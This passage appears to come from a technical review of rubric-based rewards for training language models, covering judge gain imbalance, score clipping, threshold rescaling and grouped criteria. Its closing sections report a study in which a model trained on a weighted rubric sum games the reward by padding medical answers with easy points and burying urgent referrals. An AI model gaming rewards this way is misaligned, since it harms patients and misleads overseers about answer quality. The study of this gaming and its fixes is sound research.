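If one criterion has a gain of 24 and another has a gain of 8, satisfying the first raises the average score three times as much as satisfying the second. When criteria are weighted, the influence of each is its weight times its gain, wₖΔₖ. The gain therefore has the same effect as a range in a weighted sum, but it measures how sharply the judge separates good answers from bad ones, not how important the criterion is. On the PointRubric dataset, with the small model Mistral-7B as the judge, the gains averaged 22 with a standard deviation of about 9.

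An invented example has two answers and three criteria. Answer A satisfies criteria 2 and 3, and answer B satisfies only criterion 1.

| | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | −12 | 4 | 4 | −1.33 |
| Answer B | 12 | −4 | −4 | 1.33 |
| Gain | 24 | 8 | 8 | 13.33 |

The judge is right about every criterion, yet B gets the higher reward although A satisfies more criteria.

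To explain such cases, Fan and colleagues write each score as

score = aₖ + ΔₖYₖ + εₖ

where aₖ is the mean score of answers that fail the criterion, Yₖ is 1 for an answer that satisfies it and 0 otherwise, and εₖ is whatever remains. When they subtract B's reward from A's, aₖ cancels. Writing each gain as the average gain Δ̄ plus its distance from that average then splits the difference into three parts, where K is the number of criteria and S the number that an answer satisfies:

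- base signal = Δ̄(S_A − S_B) / K
- gain imbalance = (1/K) Σ (Δₖ − Δ̄)(Y_Aₖ − Y_Bₖ)
- residual = (1/K) Σ (ε_Aₖ − ε_Bₖ)

In the example, the base signal is 13.33/3 = 4.44 in A's favour. The gain imbalance is (−5.33 − 5.33 − 10.67)/3 = −7.11, because B satisfies the criterion with the large gain. The residual is zero, so A loses by 7.11 − 4.44 = 2.67. The imbalance can also help the better answer. With Mistral-7B on PointRubric, the raw scores ranked 99.0 percent of pairs correctly when the imbalance favoured the better answer, and 86.4 percent when it favoured the worse one.

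### Why equalising the gains made things worse

The obvious remedy is to subtract aₖ from each score and divide by Δₖ, so that every criterion has a gain of 1. This requires knowing which answers really satisfy each criterion, so Fan and colleagues used datasets with such labels. They built RubricHub-6, which has six answers per question and labels from a model's review. The table gives the percentage of groups in which the rewards put every answer in the right order, before and after equalising the gains.

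| Judge and dataset | Continuous scores | Yes-or-no scores |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, PointRubric | 75.30 → 70.26 | 31.41 → 30.70 |
| Mistral-7B, RubricHub-6 | 14.87 → 12.39 | 2.30 → 3.01 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, PointRubric | 84.89 → 79.14 | 62.83 → 62.11 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, RubricHub-6 | 36.99 → 21.95 | 17.17 → 17.88 |

Accuracy fell except for yes-or-no scores on RubricHub-6, where it rose by 0.71 points (4 of 565 groups) with both judges. Fan and colleagues attribute the losses to the residuals. Dividing by the gain also divides the noise, so a residual of 3 becomes 0.125 on a criterion with a gain of 24 and 0.375 on one with a gain of 8. Criteria that the judge can barely assess therefore contribute the most noise. GDPO amplifies noise in a similar way when it divides by a small standard deviation.

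The loss of accuracy probably also came from scores that were never rescaled. If all the answers in a group satisfy a criterion, or none do, it has no measurable gain, and Fan and colleagues left its scores as they were. Any difference between answers on such a criterion is noise, but an unscaled difference of 3 outweighs satisfying two rescaled criteria, which are worth only 1 each. This would explain why the continuous scores, which had the largest units, lost the most accuracy, while the yes-or-no scores hardly changed. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence against equal gains than it first appears.

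### Limiting what one criterion can do

Instead of equalising the gains, Fan and colleagues limit how much any criterion can contribute. For each group of answers, their method works as follows:

1. Sort all the scores in the group, across answers and criteria.
2. Split them into a low cluster and a high cluster, choosing the split that keeps scores closest to the median of their own cluster.
3. Raise every score below the low median to that median, and lower every score above the high median to that one.
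4. Average the results for each answer.

In the example with answers A and B, the two medians are −4 and 4. Clipping changes the scores on criterion 1 from −12 and 12 to −4 and 4. A's average becomes 1.33 and B's becomes −1.33, so A wins.

With Mistral-7B, the method raised the share of correctly ordered groups from 75.3 to 77.2 percent and from 14.9 to 16.1 percent, compared with the unclipped scores. With Qwen3.6-27B, the share rose from 84.9 to 85.4 percent and from 37.0 to 42.1 percent. Most of the benefit came from limiting high scores. Clipping only from above ordered 1,004 of 1,964 groups correctly, and clipping on both sides ordered 1,007 correctly. On a separate test set, the unclipped scores did slightly better than the clipped ones with Qwen3.6-27B, at 81.6 against 81.0 percent.

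The gains in training were larger. Fan and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on writing tasks with GRPO, with three runs for each reward. On a writing benchmark scored from 10 to 100, the model averaged 43.3 before training, 45.8 after training on unclipped scores and 52.2 after training on clipped scores.

All these ranking results rest on the assumption that the answer satisfying more criteria is better, which is true only if every criterion has the same range of value. If criterion 1 is calling an ambulance and the others concern tone and layout, B was the better answer, and clipping reversed a correct ranking. The unclipped ranking would have been right only by luck, because the judge's confidence happened to be highest on the most important criterion.

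Fan and colleagues also tested unequal importance, with a true ranking that gave hard requirements a weight of 3 and soft ones a weight of 1. Using the same weights in the reward, instead of equal ones, improved accuracy in only four of ten settings and reduced it in four. An evaluator who knows what each criterion is worth still has to correct for the judge's gain, much as an analyst has to correct an importance weight for the range of the scale.

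### Stretching scores without moving the pass mark

On some criteria, by contrast, the scores differ too little. When a program compares a transcription with the correct text, an answer with one mistake and an answer with ten can both score above 0.9. Developers can spread these scores out using the best and worst answers in the group, as ByteDance's shopping system does.

*MatrixReward* (2026) scores each answer against the others in its group, using a method from decision analysis. It combines the group's highest score on each criterion into an ideal profile and the lowest into an anti-ideal one. An answer's reward is its distance from the anti-ideal divided by the sum of its distances from both. As in ByteDance's system, adding a worse answer to the group can reverse the order of two better ones.

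Stretching can also turn a failure into a success. If all the answers fail a criterion, a plain stretch from 0 to 1 gives full marks to the best failure. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, try to prevent this by fixing a pass threshold τ. They rescale a score s to

s′ = ℓ + (u − ℓ) · (s − min) / (max − min)

where min and max are the lowest and highest scores in the group on that criterion. The lower end ℓ is 0 if min is below τ, and 0.5 otherwise. The upper end u is 1 if max is above τ, and 0.5 otherwise. If all the scores are equal, each becomes u when they are above τ and ℓ when they are not. The table shows four invented groups with τ at 0.5.

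| Original scores | Rescaled scores |
|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.95, 0.99 | 0.50, 0.78, 1 |
| 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 | 0, 0.25, 0.50 |
| 0.40, 0.60, 0.90 | 0, 0.40, 1 |
| 0.10, 0.45, 0.60 | 0, 0.70, 1 |

Groups that pass as a whole stay at or above 0.5, and groups that fail as a whole stay at or below it. In a mixed group, however, the rule can move an individual answer to the wrong side of 0.5. In the third row, an answer that passed with 0.60 drops to 0.40, and in the fourth, an answer that failed with 0.45 rises to 0.70. Rescaling the scores below and above τ separately, so that τ always becomes 0.5, would avoid both errors.

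These errors matter because Yu and colleagues use the rescaled scores to decide whether an answer gets any reward at all. They mark some criteria as essential. An answer gets nothing if it scores below 0.5 on any essential criterion, or if it scores at least 0.5 but less than 1 on two or more of them. Otherwise its reward is the weighted sum, so extra merits can't make up for an essential failure. (Answers that repeat themselves endlessly or mix languages also get nothing.)

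The combination gives odd results in edge cases. The best answer in the second row failed, but its rescaled score is exactly 0.5, which counts as partly satisfying the criterion. Conversely, an answer that scores 0.98 on two essential criteria gets no reward if other answers in its group score 0.99 on them. Both of its rescaled scores are below 1, and the rule allows only one such score.

Yu and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model to answer questions about images and compared their method with rewards that check only the final answer. Before this training, the model averaged 73.5 on 15 benchmarks.

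| Training data | Final answer only | Rubric method |
|---|---|---|
| ViRL | 76.4 | 77.7 |
| OpenMMR | 76.4 | 78.1 |
| DeepVision | 77.4 | 78.2 |

The gains are consistent but small. They come from the entire method, which includes the rubrics, a specially trained judge and automatic checks that keep the correct values hidden from the judge. The comparison therefore can't show how much the rescaling contributed.

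### Collecting easy points

Yu and colleagues needed essential criteria because a weighted sum lets easy points offset a serious omission. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* measures what happens when a model learns to exploit this. In its experiment, researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, on medical questions with the usual rubric formula, then scored its answers in two ways. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's detailed criteria for each conversation. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. The training didn't use the appropriateness criteria.

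Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In response to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which required a referral that wasn't buried in a long text.

The paper's explanation is that criteria with equal weights add the same amount to the reward, however hard they are to meet. A correct decision about urgency requires medical judgment, while a reminder to drink water requires almost none, so a model can raise its reward more easily by adding reminders. To test this, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and scored them again. Naming one more relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, no more than a harmless paraphrase changed it.

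They then put related criteria into groups that earn points only if the answer meets every criterion in the group. Suppose a group consists of calling an ambulance (5 points), explaining the urgency (3) and asking about symptoms (2). An answer that does only the last two gets 5 of the 10 points if the criteria are scored separately and added up, but none if they are grouped. Avoiding a fault is also a condition, so an answer that recommended a dangerous dose would get no points for the group containing that condition. The table gives averages over three training runs.

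| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria tripled | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Groups rewritten, with failure conditions | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Neither tripling the weights of critical criteria nor making the answers 42 percent shorter recovered any of it. The last row shows the paper's full method, which rewrites each group as a short description and adds conditions that make the group fail, such as delaying urgent care.

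Asking the judge for one overall score worked about as well as using all-or-nothing groups, and so did a version of the full method that gave partial credit for each group, with an appropriateness of 36.3, so these results don't show that a group must be all or nothing. None of these methods rewards each criterion separately. With all the criteria in a single all-or-nothing group, the answers within about two thirds of the sampled sets received identical rewards, so the model learned nothing from those sets.

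Even the full method left the model well below its starting point on appropriateness. The method still adds the groups' scores together, so a model can still gain by writing more, and the average answer grew from 3,000 characters before training to 9,800 after. Longer answers can also raise scores on the benchmark. *KMed-31B Technical Report* subtracts about 7.8 points for every extra 1,000 characters on the hard part of HealthBench. Its model, whose answers averaged about 4,100 characters, led GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 before this adjustment but fell behind both after it.

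The appropriateness scores come from a judge model, whose agreement with physicians was slightly lower than physicians' agreement with one another (0.62 versus 0.65 on a standard measure). Two judge models given no rubric also chose the untrained model's medical answers over those of the model trained on the weighted sum, in 66 and 94 percent of the pairs with a clear preference.

In a comparison of four fields, training on a weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. In science, where a criterion might require deriving a particular result, grouping the criteria recovered much of the loss only when the groups were also rewritten. The researchers don't know why appropriateness rose in writing, but they suggest that a model trained on writing may work the extra material into the text, whereas a medical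 model adds it at the end.
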